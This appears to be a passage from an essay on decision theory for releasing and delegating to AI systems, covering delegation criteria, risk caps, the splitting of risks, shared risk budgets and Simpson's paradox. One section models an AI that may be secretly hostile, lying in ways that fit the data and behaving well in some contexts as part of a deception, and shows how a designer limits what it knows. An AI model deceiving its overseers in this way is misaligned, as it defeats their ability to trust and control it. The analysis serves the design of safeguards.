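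They did prove a related result for one quantity at a time. A person totally trusts an expert about a quantity exactly when she expects the expert's estimate to be more accurate than her own on every reasonable measure of accuracy. An assessor could use this to judge a system in each context separately, comparing its forecasts there with those of the people it would replace.

Even when delegating a decision is better than making it alone, asking for advice may be better still. *local trust*, an online post that explains Dorst and colleagues' work, describes a forecaster, Alice, who may be 75% or 100% confident of rain. If you know only that she is at least 75% confident, you think the chance of rain is 75%, but if you know she is exactly 75% confident, you think it is 70%. If we add a bet that costs 72 cents and pays $1 if it rains, Alice would take it for you in both cases, for an average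 gain of 3 cents. If it always rains when she is certain, five in every six of these bets come from a forecast of exactly 75% and lose 2 cents each on average, while the sixth gains 28 cents. Letting Alice bet therefore gains 18 cents over the six occasions, while hearing her forecast and betting only when she is certain gains 28. Similarly, a developer might release a system as an adviser in a context where it should not yet act alone.

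### Averaging over the problems that will arise

People usually commit to a system before they know which problems it will meet. Herrmann and colleagues therefore offer another criterion, which averages over a distribution of problems. To keep the mathematics manageable, they make each problem a gamble that the decision-maker either accepts or rejects, and rejecting always pays 0. They score a decision-maker as follows:

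loss = average cost of losing gambles accepted + average value of winning gambles rejected

gain = average value of winning gambles accepted

score = loss − gain

A lower score is better, so the principal should delegate if the agent's score over the problems it would meet is no higher than her own score over the problems she would meet. If both would meet the same problems, she only needs to compare their losses.

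Greater accuracy doesn't always make up for misalignment. In one example, a box is equally likely to contain −5, 3 or 8. Alice, the principal, would always open it, for an expected payoff of 2. Bob, the agent, first learns one value that is not in the box, but he values every payoff at either 4 more or 3 less than Alice does, with equal probability. He therefore opens some boxes that she would want closed and leaves others closed that she would want open. Delegating gives Alice an expected payoff of 23/12, or about 1.92, so she should decide for herself. Herrmann and colleagues reach the same conclusion, although their score of −0.92 for Bob doesn't match their own table of outcomes. Under the definition above, his score is −1 and Alice's is −2.

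The verdict can reverse depending on which boxes someone can access. In another example, Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and values, but Bob has access to two extra boxes. Each encounters one of their available boxes at random.

| Box | Equally likely payoffs | Average payoff | Decision | Loss | Gain | Available to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6, 3, 9 | 2 | Open | 2 | 4 | Both |
| 2 | −8, −4, 12 | 0 | Open | 4 | 4 | Both |
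| 3 | −10, 2, 3 | −1.67 | Leave | 1.67 | 0 | Both |
| 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.5 | Open | 0 | 2.5 | Bob |
| 5 | 5, 5, 5 | 5 | Open | 0 | 5 | Bob |

Alice's average loss over three boxes is 2.56 and her average gain is 2.67, so her score is −0.11. Bob's average loss over five boxes is 1.53 and his average gain is 3.1, so his score is −1.57. Alice should therefore delegate, which raises her expected payoff from 0.67 to 1.9. Bob could charge her up to 1.23 without leaving her worse off. Herrmann and colleagues add that she could gain even from an agent that tried to harm her, provided that its worst option for her was better than her own best option. But wider reach can also leave the principal much worse off, because an AI system may be able to manipulate people or enter high-stakes automated negotiations, which would expose her to problems she would never have met herself.

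The score does not always agree with expected payoff, because it also penalises missed gains. Suppose that Alice alone always receives 1, while Bob is equally likely to meet a box that pays 3 or a box with an even chance of −10 or 4. He sensibly leaves the second box closed. Delegating to Bob has an expected payoff of 1.5, compared with 1 for Alice alone, but Bob's score is −0.5 and Alice's is −1. The score penalises him for refusing a gamble that she would also have refused. Expected payoff is therefore a safer guide when the agent's reach differs from the principal's.

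### An average over problems is an aggregate criterion

Herrmann and colleagues use "context-specific delegation" to mean two different things: delegating particular types of problem, and accepting delegation in expectation. Delegation in expectation averages over every problem the agent will meet, so it works like an aggregate threshold for net benefit and can approve an agent that does serious harm in one class of problems.

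Adding a sixth box to the example shows this. Alice always loses 5 when Bob opens it, and he always opens it because his values differ from hers in this one case. All six boxes are equally common.

| | Alice's expected payoff | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Alice decides alone, boxes 1–3 | 0.67 | −0.11 |
| Bob decides, boxes 1–6 | 0.75 | −0.47 |
| Bob decides, but Alice keeps box 6 closed | 1.58 | −1.31 |

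On either measure, delegating all six boxes is better than not delegating, so it meets the criterion. Alice would do about twice as well if she could exclude the sixth box, but a single comparison between Bob and Alice would never show this. The result is also fragile, since delegating all six would fail the criterion if the sixth box made up more than about 18% of the problems Bob meets.

The rain bet does support context-specific thresholds. It shows that an agent may deserve trust on a narrow set of problems but not on a wider one, and that a principal can establish this without removing every disagreement.

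Theorems 3.2 and 3.4 show that universal delegation needs near-perfect alignment, but this is no argument against judging a system by its overall effect. The theorems concern a principal who wants to do at least as well in every possible problem, which is a far stricter requirement than any aggregate threshold.

On its own, the reach example favours an aggregate rule because it uses an average to justify delegating everything. The scoring method becomes context-specific only if the principal applies it separately to each class of problems and can delegate some classes without the others. The mathematics allows this, and, as with separate release decisions, her average payoff then cannot fall if the contexts do not affect each other.

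Some decision-makers will not let good and bad results offset each other so freely. *When is using AI the rational choice?* (Lehner and Yeo, 2025) models a clinic that is considering AI to help detect cancer. In its invented figures, the AI raises the share of cancers that clinicians detect from 72.5% to 80% and the value of the outcomes to the clinic from 0.18 to 0.40. The paper then adds a heavy penalty for each cancer that a clinician missed because of the AI and would otherwise have found. Reviews would usually uncover these errors but would seldom notice a cancer found thanks to the AI. With these effects included, the value of using the AI falls to 0.15, so the clinic has reason to refuse a system that improves diagnosis. A regulator concerned with patients' health would count the same results differently, so a threshold for net benefit has to specify whose benefit it measures.

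### The assumptions behind the results

Herrmann and colleagues assume that principal and agent are both Bayesian, meaning that each has definite probabilities, updates them on new evidence and maximises expected utility. They accept that this rarely holds in practice. An AI system based on a neural network may prefer x to y, y to z and z to x, or its preferences may change with the context. They defend the assumption as a standard of rational delegation from which people can make adjustments. They also argue that it sets a lower bound on the difficulty of delegation, because if universal delegation requires near-perfect alignment even when the agent is rational and well understood, it will be no easier with an opaque system.

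The argument from a lower bound is sound, but it covers only the negative result. A principal may sensibly hand some tasks to a rational agent whose possible beliefs and values she can list, but it doesn't follow that she can do so with a system whose aims she cannot describe. If the system's preferences change with the context, good results in one context are weak evidence of good results in another. That is a reason to test each context separately before delegating in it.

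Herrmann and colleagues consider only choices to accept or reject a gamble. They do this for convenience and expect that others could relax the restriction. For now, it excludes problems with many options, and tasks where each decision affects the next, which make up much of what AI agents do. Their assumption that the distribution of problems is known is harder to defend. The principal must know how often each problem would arise with and without the agent, and a developer cannot know this for a new system with millions of users.

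One remedy is to learn from experience. Herrmann and colleagues sketch a version in which the principal repeatedly chooses whether to delegate and updates her choice as results come in. In their preliminary simulations, a standard learning algorithm settled on the better policy, at least when payoffs didn't vary much. They acknowledge that trial and error is less useful as the stakes rise. A developer can use it to learn how often a system misfiles invoices, but not how often the system would contribute to a catastrophe.

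### A system that is wholly aligned or wholly hostile

*Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) models a designer who relies on an AI to decide which patients to treat but cannot tell whether the AI is fully aligned with them or fully opposed. The designer limits the AI by controlling what it knows about the patients. Treating a patient is worth 1 if the patient needs it and −1 if not, and leaving a patient untreated is worth 0. The designer knows from past data what share of each subgroup needs treatment and would notice if the AI contradicted this, but a hostile AI can tell any lie that fits the data.

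In the opening example, 40% of patients need treatment, and the designer lets the AI see a trait that 40% of patients have. At best, the trait marks exactly the patients who need treatment and an aligned AI reports this, for a payoff of 0.4. But a hostile AI could claim that nobody with the trait needs treatment and that two-thirds of the others do. Two-thirds of 60% is 40%, so the claim matches the overall share of patients who need treatment. The designer then treats the 60% without the trait, none of whom need it, and the payoff is −0.6.

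The designer can limit the damage by revealing less. Suppose only 25% of patients need treatment, and the designer reveals a trait that separates 1% of patients from the rest. The designer would treat the other 99% only if the AI claimed that half of them need treatment, which it cannot credibly do. At most, the 1% with the trait are exposed to mistreatment.

How much to reveal depends on the weight the designer puts on the worst case, which one can read as the probability that the AI is hostile. Where fewer than a third or more than two-thirds of a subgroup need treatment, the designer should let the AI sort patients fully if this probability is below 50% and tell it nothing if it is above. In more evenly divided subgroups, the designer can also reveal a trait that separates only some of the patients. Fudenberg and Liang give an example with two such subgroups, in which 65% and 52% of patients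 need treatment. By their formulas, the designer should start to restrict the AI when the probability of hostility passes 12.5% in the first subgroup and about 48% in the second. In every subgroup, the designer should stop relying on the AI when the probability passes 50%.

Context-specific thresholds are harder to justify if the main danger is that a system is secretly hostile. That danger is present in every context, and good behaviour in one may be part of the deception. Separate limits then help while distrust is moderate, but strong distrust is a reason to withdraw the system everywhere.

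The single 50% cut-off also depends on the AI being able to do as much good as harm in each subgroup, and an extension of the model shows that this need not be true. For example, in a subgroup where 40% of patients need treatment, the designer might know that no trait could identify patients whose chance of needing it is below 30% or above 90%. An aligned AI could then do twice as much good there as a hostile one could do harm, so the designer should rely on the AI until the probability that it is hostile exceeds two-thirds. Different contexts can therefore justify different limits even when the AI is equally likely to be hostile in all of them. Fudenberg and Liang leave partial alignment, which Herrmann and colleagues allow for, to later work.

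## Why a cap on risk depends on how the risk is divided

An assessor who applies a cap must first decide what counts as a single risk. The same system can pass under one description of its risks and fail under another, even if the finer description gives the developer no new option. When a developer instead weighs expected benefit against expected harm, the value of releasing the system is the same however its risks are described.

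### One system in ten contexts

Suppose a regulator caps the annual chance of a serious incident at 1 in 10,000, and a system has ten contexts, each with an annual chance of 0.5 in 10,000. If the cap applies to each context, all ten pass. If it applies to the whole system, the regulator needs to know the chance of an incident in at least one context, which can't be calculated from the ten figures alone.

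If the contexts fail independently, the chance of at least one incident is

1 − (1 − 0.00005)¹⁰ ≈ 4.999 in 10,000

so the system exceeds the cap about five times over. But the ten figures might all describe the same event, such as a theft of the model's weights that would cause an incident in every context at once. In that case the chance is only 0.5 in 10,000 and the system passes.

These cases lie almost at the two ends of the possible range. For any set of contexts with risks p₁ to pₙ,

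largest pᵢ ≤ chance of at least one incident ≤ p₁ + … + pₙ

The total risk is at least the largest single risk, because any incident in the riskiest context counts toward the total. It is at most the sum of the risks, because the sum counts every possible incident at least once and counts an incident that affects two contexts twice. An assessor can therefore refuse a system if the risk in any one context exceeds the cap, and can pass it if the sum is within the cap. Here the total could be anywhere from 0.5 to 5 and the cap is 1, so the assessor has to know how far failures in different contexts depend on each other.

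Suppose that s in 10,000 of each context's risk comes from a failure shared by all ten contexts, and that the rest is independent. The total risk is then roughly s + 10 × (0.5 − s) in 10,000, which falls to 1 in 10,000 only when s reaches 0.44, or about 89% of each context's risk. A general-purpose model could have this much shared risk, since one way of getting round its safeguards may work everywhere, but an assessor would need good evidence for it. For risks this small, assuming independence is the cautious choice, because it gives a total very close to the upper bound.

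Dependence between failures also exposes a weakness in the cap. Suppose each context that has an incident loses $100 million. The expected loss is $50,000 a year whether the failures are independent or coincide. Independent failures would nearly always cost $100 million at a time, while coinciding failures would cost $1 billion at once. The cap on the whole system forbids the independent failures and allows the coinciding ones, although most people would fear a single $1 billion loss more than separate losses of $100 million.

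### The de minimis principle and the splitting objection

Philosophers have met the same difficulty in debating the de minimis principle, which allows a decision-maker to ignore a small enough risk. In *Against the De Minimis Principle*, Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020) note that some writers apply the limit to the probability of a harm and others to its expected value. They also distinguish ignoring a risk from accepting it, since a patient may accept a high risk of side effects from a medicine without ignoring it. A cap is a rule about accepting risk, but both kinds of rule compare the probability of a described outcome with a fixed level, so both depend on how the outcome is described.

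The principle appeals to people because maximizing expected utility can lead to strange choices when probabilities are tiny. In *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, Smith imagines a stranger who threatens to order a nuclear strike unless Smith hands over his wallet. Even if the threat has only a one-in-a-billion chance of being real, a strike that killed several billion people would mean that refusing causes several deaths in expectation, which is surely worse than losing a wallet. Smith also considers someone who believes that no number of cured headaches could justify killing an innocent person. If she represents this belief by assigning such a death infinite disutility, she can never drive to a pharmacy for a friend's painkillers, because any chance of a fatal accident outweighs everything else. Ignoring very small probabilities gives the ordinary answer in both cases.

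The objection has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A decision-maker may ignore any outcome whose probability is below some level t.
2. An assessor can divide any harmful outcome into more specific outcomes that do not overlap, and can continue until each has a probability below t.
3. Someone who may ignore each of these specific outcomes may ignore all of them together.
4. The decision-maker may therefore ignore any harmful outcome, however probable it is.

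Smith illustrates this with a man who wants to drill into a wall to hang a painting. One in 10,000 similar houses has asbestos in its walls. Half of these have blue asbestos and half have brown, and the two kinds are equally harmful. If he may ignore any risk with a probability below 1 in 15,000, he must still consider the risk of releasing asbestos. But if he lists blue and brown asbestos separately, each has a probability of 1 in 20,000 and he may ignore both. Maximizing expected utility leads to the same decision with either list.

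Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, describes two military commanders who each want to test a missile and have an absolute duty not to kill civilians. Each missile has a 0.4% chance of going astray, and each commander ignores any possibility below 0.3%. If it went astray, Boris's missile would hit a building with 100 people inside, while Doris's would be equally likely to hit a building with 99 people or one with 101. Boris may not fire, because the chance of killing 100 people is above his limit. Doris may fire, because each of her two bad outcomes has a probability of only 0.2%, even though the expected number of deaths is 0.4 in both cases. This result doesn't depend on how the outcomes are worded, because Doris's two outcomes really are different. Barrington adds that a commander could ignore a risk however large it was, if it were divided among enough different buildings.

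Lundgren and Stefánsson divide the risk by who bears it. Suppose a chemical gives each of 10 million people an independent one in a million chance of dying. In a town of 10,000 people, the chance that anyone dies is about 1%, and the town council might reasonably treat it as negligible. If every council does so, about ten people across the country will die, and the chance that nobody does is around 1 in 22,000. Applying the principle town by town can therefore mean treating an almost certain death as trivial. Applying it to the whole population over time avoids this result, but a regulator would have to account for the chemical's long-run effects and for other chemicals that industry may later introduce. Lundgren and Stefánsson argue that no ordinary decision-maker can do this, so the principle no longer saves effort, which was its main attraction.

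They also object to ignoring small risks completely. If two playground paints are identical except that one carries a tiny risk of cancer, the safer paint is plainly better, yet someone who ignores the risk has no reason to choose it. This objection doesn't apply to a cap as long as the regulator still counts the risks below it. Both paints might pass, but the regulator would still prefer the safer one because its expected harm is lower.

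### Replies that fix the right division

Most replies to the splitting objection restrict premise 2 by naming one division as the correct one. Smith shows that the finest division available can't fill this role, although it is a natural candidate because a more detailed description leaves less out. Drilling into the wall could release plaster, wood and concrete in millions of combinations, each with a probability below the limit. A decision-maker who ignored all of them would have no outcomes left to evaluate.

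One might instead reject premise 3 and limit the total probability that a decision-maker may ignore. Pruss (2022), in a blog post, objects that this leaves open which possibilities to ignore. He imagines a game that pays a random whole number of dollars between −1 and some large N. If N is 998, there are 1,000 equally likely results and the average prize is $498.50. A player who may ignore a total probability of 1% can drop ten results. Dropping the ten lowest raises the average to $503.50, while dropping the ten highest lowers it to $493.50.

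*Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen, 2022) examines several versions of the principle. One of them, tail discounting, ranks outcomes from worst to best. According to the online essay *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, it ignores only the very best and very worst outcomes, and only if their probabilities are tiny. Splitting an outcome into equally good parts doesn't change its place in the ranking. For a release decision, the very worst outcomes are the ones it is most important not to ignore, but the ranking is still useful. A regulator can cap the chance of losing $100 million or more from any cause, and the result will be the same however an assessor describes the causes.

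Moral philosophers have proposed dividing risk by individual person. *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty* (Aboodi, Borer and Enoch, 2008) defends moral theories that may permit acting against someone who is very probably not innocent. Critics point out that these theories might permit acting against X and against Y even though the chance that at least one of them is innocent is too high. Aboodi and colleagues reply that rights belong to individuals, not groups, so the combined probability has no moral weight of its own.

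Regulatory limits on individual risk resemble this view. In the UK nuclear industry, according to Koessler and colleagues, a member of the public's risk of death is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Such a limit protects each person from carrying too much of the risk, but it does not limit the total number of deaths, which grows with the number of people exposed. Because the limit applies to each plant, a person who lives near two plants could also face twice the limit.

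Smith's own reply replaces probability with what he calls normic risk. An outcome has low normic risk if it would be abnormal, meaning that it would need a special explanation. A fatal crash on a short, familiar drive would need one, such as failed brakes, but a losing lottery ticket would not. Smith uses abnormality to decide which outcomes to consider, then weights those outcomes by probability as usual. He assumes that "A or B" is as abnormal as the less abnormal of the two. So if "blue or brown asbestos" is normal enough to consider, at least one of the colours is too, and splitting the risk by colour can no longer remove all of it.

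Smith acknowledges a problem with this rule. For example, twenty supports might hold up a damaged roof that will fall if any one of them fails. If the failure of each particular support would be abnormal, the rule implies that the failure of at least one would be abnormal too. But if each support had an independent 2% chance of failing, the roof would have a 33% chance of falling. Lundgren and Stefánsson (2023), in *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis Principle?*, add that the most extreme harms are often the most abnormal. Very high levels of radon, a natural radioactive gas, are both rarer and more dangerous than ordinary levels. This problem would also rule out normic risk as a basis for releasing AI systems, since almost any serious accident would need a special explanation and so count as abnormal.

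Risk managers have been less troubled by the puzzle. Mumpower (1986), in *An Analysis of the de minimis Strategy for Risk Management*, expected a de minimis limit to be beneficial or harmless in most cases, but warned that the risk actually ignored could sometimes differ greatly from the nominal level. A limit of one in a million for each chemical, for example, would let 200 chemicals expose a person to a combined risk of up to 200 in a million. *Dealing with Uncertainty About Risk in Risk Management* also advises that the definition of de minimis risk should account for possible multiple sources of risk. Stefánsson and Lundgren (2022), in *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?*, report that Aven and Seif defend the principle as a useful perspective in practice.

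The practical defence is reasonable for a regulator that chooses its units in advance and checks the total from time to time. But none of the replies provides a division that is correct for every purpose. A figure such as 1 in 10,000 therefore means little unless the regulator specifies whether it applies per person, per context, per system or per developer.

### Limits on accidents by number of deaths

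Regulators of hazardous industries often set different limits for accidents of different sizes. They use an FN-curve, a graph of the yearly frequency F(n) of accidents that kill at least n people. They draw a criterion line C(n) on the same graph and judge a system tolerable if its curve never rises above the line. Accidents of the same size count together whatever their cause, so listing blue and brown asbestos separately would not loosen the limit.

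Evans and Verlander (1997), in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, nevertheless argue that such lines can lead to unreasonable and inconsistent conclusions. Evans and Høj (2023), in *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander*, restate the argument with the measure

v = the largest value of F(n) ÷ C(n) over all n

A system is tolerable if v is at most 1. The value of v depends only on the point where the curve comes closest to the line, or rises furthest above it. A regulator who uses v to choose between systems follows a minimax rule, which picks the option whose worst feature is least bad.

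The judgement can be unreasonable because it ignores the rest of the curve. Suppose the limit is the line C(n) = 1/n, which allows one accident with at least ten deaths every ten years. (Real limits are far stricter, but round numbers simplify the arithmetic.) A system that has 0.12 accidents a year, each killing ten people, causes an average of 1.2 deaths a year. Its v is 1.2, so it fails. A second system's curve follows the line exactly up to 100 deaths and then drops to zero. Its v is 1, so it passes, but it causes an average of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 deaths a year, or about 5.2.

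The inconsistency appears when a regulator combines systems. Evans and Høj describe a system with 0.1 accidents a year that kill ten people each and another with 0.01 accidents a year that kill 100 each. Both have a v of 1, so each is just tolerable. Under Evans and Verlander's test of consistency, two systems that are each just tolerable should also be just tolerable together when measured against the sum of their limits, which here is 2/n. The combined frequency of accidents with at least ten deaths is 0.11 a year, so F(n) ÷ C(n) at ten deaths is 0.11 × 10 ÷ 2, or 0.55. At 100 deaths it is 0.5. The combined system therefore has a v of 0.55 and seems to be well within its limit, although the accidents are the same.

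If the regulator instead held the combined system to the original line of 1/n, v would be 1.1 and the system would fail. For a developer with two contexts, the same accidents could therefore be just tolerable if the regulator draws a line for each context, comfortably tolerable if it adds the lines together, or intolerable if it keeps one line for everything.

Evans and Verlander recommend minimising expected disutility, or average harm. Expected disutility adds up across systems, so if two systems are each at their limits, the combined system is exactly at the combined limit. Someone who considers one accident with 100 deaths worse than ten accidents with ten deaths each can give the single accident a higher disutility than the ten combined, and the totals will still add up.

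A supporter of criterion lines could reject the test of consistency, because people who live near two plants may feel that a second plant is no reason to double the risk they must tolerate. This is a fair objection to adding the limits, but it does not answer the other criticism, that the lines ignore most of the curve. A regulator who accepts this objection must also set one limit for everything that affects the same people, and so estimate those risks together.

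### Splitting risks to pass a limit

A cap on each context gives a developer a reason to define more contexts. If programming carries a risk of 6 in 10,000 a year and the cap is 1 in 10,000, the developer could divide programming into seven products for different languages or customers, each with a risk of about 0.86 in 10,000. All seven would pass, and the public would face the same danger as before. A developer may also have honest commercial reasons to sell separate products, and a regulator could not tell its motive from a list of contexts.

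A cap on average harm per use instead encourages developers to merge contexts. In the earlier example of contexts A and B, with expected harms of 2 and 90 per use, a cap of 20 would exclude B if the regulator assessed it alone. If the developer merges B with the much larger A, the average is 10.8 and both pass.

A regulator can guard against either tactic by setting the contexts before anyone estimates their risks. It can also cap the yearly risk of the whole system, which stays the same however the contexts are divided. The developer could still release two systems instead of one, so the regulator would also have to define what counts as a system or cap the developer's total yearly risk across all its systems.

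The main argument for keeping caps despite these difficulties, rather than relying on net benefit, is that a cap works as a commitment. This is one reason why Koessler and colleagues favour limits fixed in advance. A test of net benefit is easier to argue away, because a company that wants to release a system can always find more benefit. It might claim, for example, a one in a million chance of a medical discovery worth $10 trillion. That adds $10 million to the expected benefit, and nobody could show that such a small probability was wrong. The claim works like the stranger's threat in Smith's example, but it would make no difference under a cap.

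But Koessler and colleagues also warn that risk thresholds may encourage companies to produce artificially low estimates. Once the limit is settled, a company can only argue about the estimate or how the risk is divided. A commitment to a number is therefore weak unless the company also commits in advance to the contexts and to a method of estimating their risks. Even then, a cap will sometimes exclude a system whose benefits would have justified a slightly higher risk.

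### Sharing out a total cap

A cap on the whole system prevents splitting, but if the regulator can only accept or refuse everything, one dangerous context can keep several useful ones closed. The regulator can avoid this by treating the cap as a budget and letting the developer choose which contexts to spend it on. Suppose the total cap is 10 and a system has three contexts:

| | Tutoring | Programming | Laboratory advice | All three |
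|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 2 | 6 | 5 | 13 |
| Benefit | 20 | 30 | 10 | 60 |
| Benefit per unit of risk | 10 | 5 | 2 | 4.6 |

The risks are in the same units as the cap, and for now they simply add up. The result depends on how the regulator applies the cap:

| Rule | Contexts released | Risk | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One decision for the whole system | None | 0 | 0 |
| Equal cap of 3.3 for each context | Tutoring | 2 | 20 |
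| Shared budget of 10 | Tutoring and programming | 8 | 50 |

A single decision for the whole system excludes all three contexts because their total risk is 13, above the cap of 10. Equal caps exclude programming, even though it offers the largest benefit and tutoring leaves most of the budget unused. With a shared budget, the developer can consider every combination within the cap. Of these, tutoring and programming together bring the most benefit. Programming and laboratory advice together would exceed the cap, with a total risk of 11.

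The shared budget implies a common price on risk. In symbols, the developer chooses contexts to maximise total benefit, Σbᵢ, while keeping total risk, Σrᵢ, within the cap. If it charges each context a price λ for every unit of risk, it should release context i when

bᵢ > λ × rᵢ

Subtracting any amount between 2 and 5 units of benefit for each unit of risk gives the right answer here. With a deduction of 3, for example, tutoring is worth 20 − 6 = 14 and programming 30 − 18 = 12, while laboratory advice is worth 10 − 15 = −5 and stays closed. If the developer could open a context partially, it would use the remaining 2 units of risk to serve two-fifths of the requests for laboratory advice. Total benefit would rise to 54, and the deduction would be exactly 2, because one more unit of allowed risk would add 2 units of benefit.

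Requiring the same minimum benefit per unit of risk in every context turns the cap back into a test of net benefit for each context. The minimum is higher when the risk budget is scarcer. This rule also prevents a developer from getting around the cap by dividing contexts. If the developer splits programming into two halves, each with a risk of 3 and a benefit of 15, each half still provides a benefit of 5 per unit of risk, so the decision is unchanged. Under a fixed cap of 3.3 per context, both halves would pass. If the developer then split laboratory advice into halves with a risk of 2.5 each, everything would pass and the total risk would be 13. With a common minimum, the developer gains from a finer division only if some of the resulting parts have more benefit for their risk than others.

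Under separate caps, by contrast, the benefit needed to justify a unit of risk differs between contexts. An equal cap of 3.3 on each context excludes programming, which yields 5 units of benefit per unit of risk, but would admit a context with a risk of 3 and a benefit of 1. Replacing that context with half of programming would add 14 units of benefit at the same risk.

Opening every context whose benefit per unit of risk meets a common minimum can fail when contexts are large and the developer must open each one fully or not at all. Suppose the cap on total risk is 10, and three contexts have risks of 6, 5 and 5 and benefits of 31, 25 and 25. The best choice is to open the two contexts with a risk of 5, for a total benefit of 50. But the context with a risk of 6 has slightly more benefit per unit of risk, so any minimum low enough to admit the other two also admits it, which brings the total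 risk to 16. A developer with only a few contexts should therefore compare whole combinations. A common minimum will come close to the best result when there are many small contexts.

Dependence between failures also complicates the budget. Expected harms always add up across contexts, but the chance of at least one incident can be lower than the sum of the separate chances. Suppose the risk figures are chances in 10,000 and every incident in laboratory advice would come from a failure that also caused one in programming. Once programming is open, laboratory advice adds nothing to the chance of an incident. The total for all three contexts is then at most 8, and the developer can release everything for a benefit of 60. The developer should therefore weigh a context's benefit against the risk it adds to those already open, which an assessor cannot work out from the context's own figure.

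A shared budget also does not account for who bears the risk. In the example, programming uses 6 of the 8 units, and the people its failures would harm may not be those who benefit from it. A regulator that accepts Aboodi and colleagues' argument about individual rights would want to limit the risk to each person as well as the total risk. Individual limits would sometimes reduce the total benefit, but they would not necessarily require an equal cap for every context.

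Sharing a budget also leaves open whether it belongs to each developer or to the whole industry. If ten developers each have a budget of 10, the public may face a total risk of 100, which is again Lundgren and Stefánsson's problem of local and global limits. A regulator could set one budget for the industry and let developers trade shares in it, so that they would all face the same price per unit of risk. To run this market, the regulator would need risk estimates that were comparable between developers.

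### The "globally at least equivalent" principle

French rail regulation offers a way to limit total risk without setting a numerical cap. Under the principle of *globalement au moins équivalent* ("globally at least equivalent"), a new or modified transport system, taken as a whole, must be at least as safe as existing systems that provide a comparable service.

The principle lets designers accept more risk in one part of a system if they reduce it elsewhere. Suppose an existing service has risks of 4, 3 and 3 in its three parts, for a total of 10, and its replacement would have risks of 2, 6 and 1, for a total of 9. The replacement passes because its total is lower. It would fail a rule that no part may become more dangerous, because the risk in the second part rises from 3 to 6. As with a shared budget, dividing the parts more finely cannot change the result, as long as the assessor adds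 up the same harms for both systems.

The principle is harder to apply to a general-purpose AI system. A regulator could compare an AI tutor with human tutors or older software, but many uses have no established equivalent. The regulator must also decide whether to compare risk per use or per year. An AI tutor that caused half as much harm per lesson but gave ten times as many lessons would cause five times as much harm in total.

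## Which division into contexts to use

Dividing a system's uses into contexts can clarify a comparison between two systems, but it can also reverse the result. An assessor may correctly find that one system is safer in every context while the other is safer overall.

### A safer model that fails more often

Suppose a developer has records of 10,000 tasks for an old model and another 10,000 for the new model that would replace it. (For now, assume that the observed failure rates are the true ones.)

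| | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 9 of 9,000 (0.10%) | 50 of 1,000 (5%) | 59 of 10,000 (0.59%) |
| New model | 4 of 5,000 (0.08%) | 200 of 5,000 (4%) | 204 of 10,000 (2.04%) |

The new model fails less often than the old one on both easy and hard tasks, but more than three times as often overall, because people trust it with harder work. Half of its tasks were hard, compared with a tenth of the old model's. A 1% limit on the overall failure rate would rule out the new model and allow the old one. A 4.5% limit in each context would allow the new model for all tasks and the old one only for easy tasks.

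Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox, after a 1951 paper by E. H. Simpson, although others had described it about half a century earlier. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) gives the example of early Covid-19 data, in which the death rate among known cases was higher in Italy than in China overall, but higher in China within every age group.

The reversal is possible because each overall rate is an average weighted by the usage mix, and the two mixes differ. On the new model's tasks, the old model would have failed 2.55% of the time. On the old model's tasks, the new one would have failed only 0.47% of the time. The difference between the overall rates therefore has two parts:

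change in overall rate = Σ wᵢ × (r′ᵢ − rᵢ) + Σ (w′ᵢ − wᵢ) × r′ᵢ

Here wᵢ is the share of use in context i, rᵢ is the failure rate there, and the primes mark the new model. The better model lowers the overall rate by 0.12 percentage points and the harder mix raises it by 1.57, for a net rise of 1.45. The new model exceeds the 1% limit because of the harder workload, and the old model would exceed it too on the same work.

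An assessor can rule out a reversal in advance if both models face the same mix of contexts, or if one model does better in its worst context than the other does in its best. Neither condition holds here, because the models face different mixes and the new model fails far more often on hard tasks than the old one does on easy tasks.

### The sure-thing principle

A model that is better for every kind of task seems obviously the better choice. Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, called the principle behind this thought the sure-thing principle. If someone would prefer one act to another on learning that an event had occurred, and also on learning that it had not, she should prefer that act before she learns either. Savage illustrated this with a businessman who is considering buying a property before a presidential election. He would buy it if he knew that the Republican would win,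 and also if he knew that the Democrat would, so he decides to buy it without knowing.

The mathematician Colin Blyth objected in 1972 that the principle can fail in cases of Simpson's paradox. Pearl (2016), in *The Sure-Thing Principle*, describes Blyth's guessing game, which one can play with the two models' records. A player chooses a model, draws records at random until one from that model comes up, and wins a dollar if the task succeeded. She would choose the new model if she knew the task would be easy, and also if she knew it would be hard. But if she doesn't know which, she should choose the old model, which gives her a 99.41% chance of winning instead of 97.96%.

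Richard Jeffrey found a simpler counterexample. Suppose the election is for mayor, the businessman thinks the Democrat would be a disaster for the city, and buying the property would improve the Democrat's chances. Buying may then be a terrible deal before the election, even though it would be a good one afterwards whoever had won.

Pearl replies that the principle needs a condition, which Savage's own example met without his stating it. The choice must not change the probability of the event:

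P(B | do(f)) = P(B | do(g))

where f and g are the two acts, B is the event, and "do" means that the agent brings the act about instead of merely observing it. With this condition, both acts average the same classes with the same weights, so an act that is better in each class must be better overall. In Blyth's game, choosing the new model raises the chance of drawing a hard task from 10% to 50%, so the condition fails. According to Pearl, Blyth recalled that the game at first worried Savage, who later denied that it was a counterexample. Pearl considers it a counterexample to Savage's wording but not to the principle with the condition added. Malinas (2001), in *Simpson's Paradox*, also regards the supposed counterexamples as spurious.

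Jeffrey had proposed a stricter condition, that the event be statistically independent of the act. Pearl calls this overkill, because it also excludes cases where people with different needs choose different acts. For example, the records show that customers tend to give hard tasks to the new model, but a customer's choice of model won't make her own task any harder. Her choice meets Pearl's condition, so she should use the new model whether her task is easy or hard. The developer can't reason this way, because releasing the new model changes which tasks people hand over.

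The principle also requires the classes to form a partition, a result that Pearl credits to Aumann and colleagues. Suppose easy, medium and hard tasks are equally common, and a change to the system is worth 3 on medium tasks and −2 on the others. The change averages 0.5 on "easy or medium" tasks and on "medium or hard" tasks, but −1/3 over all tasks. Both class averages are positive because both classes include the medium tasks.

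### When the total should decide

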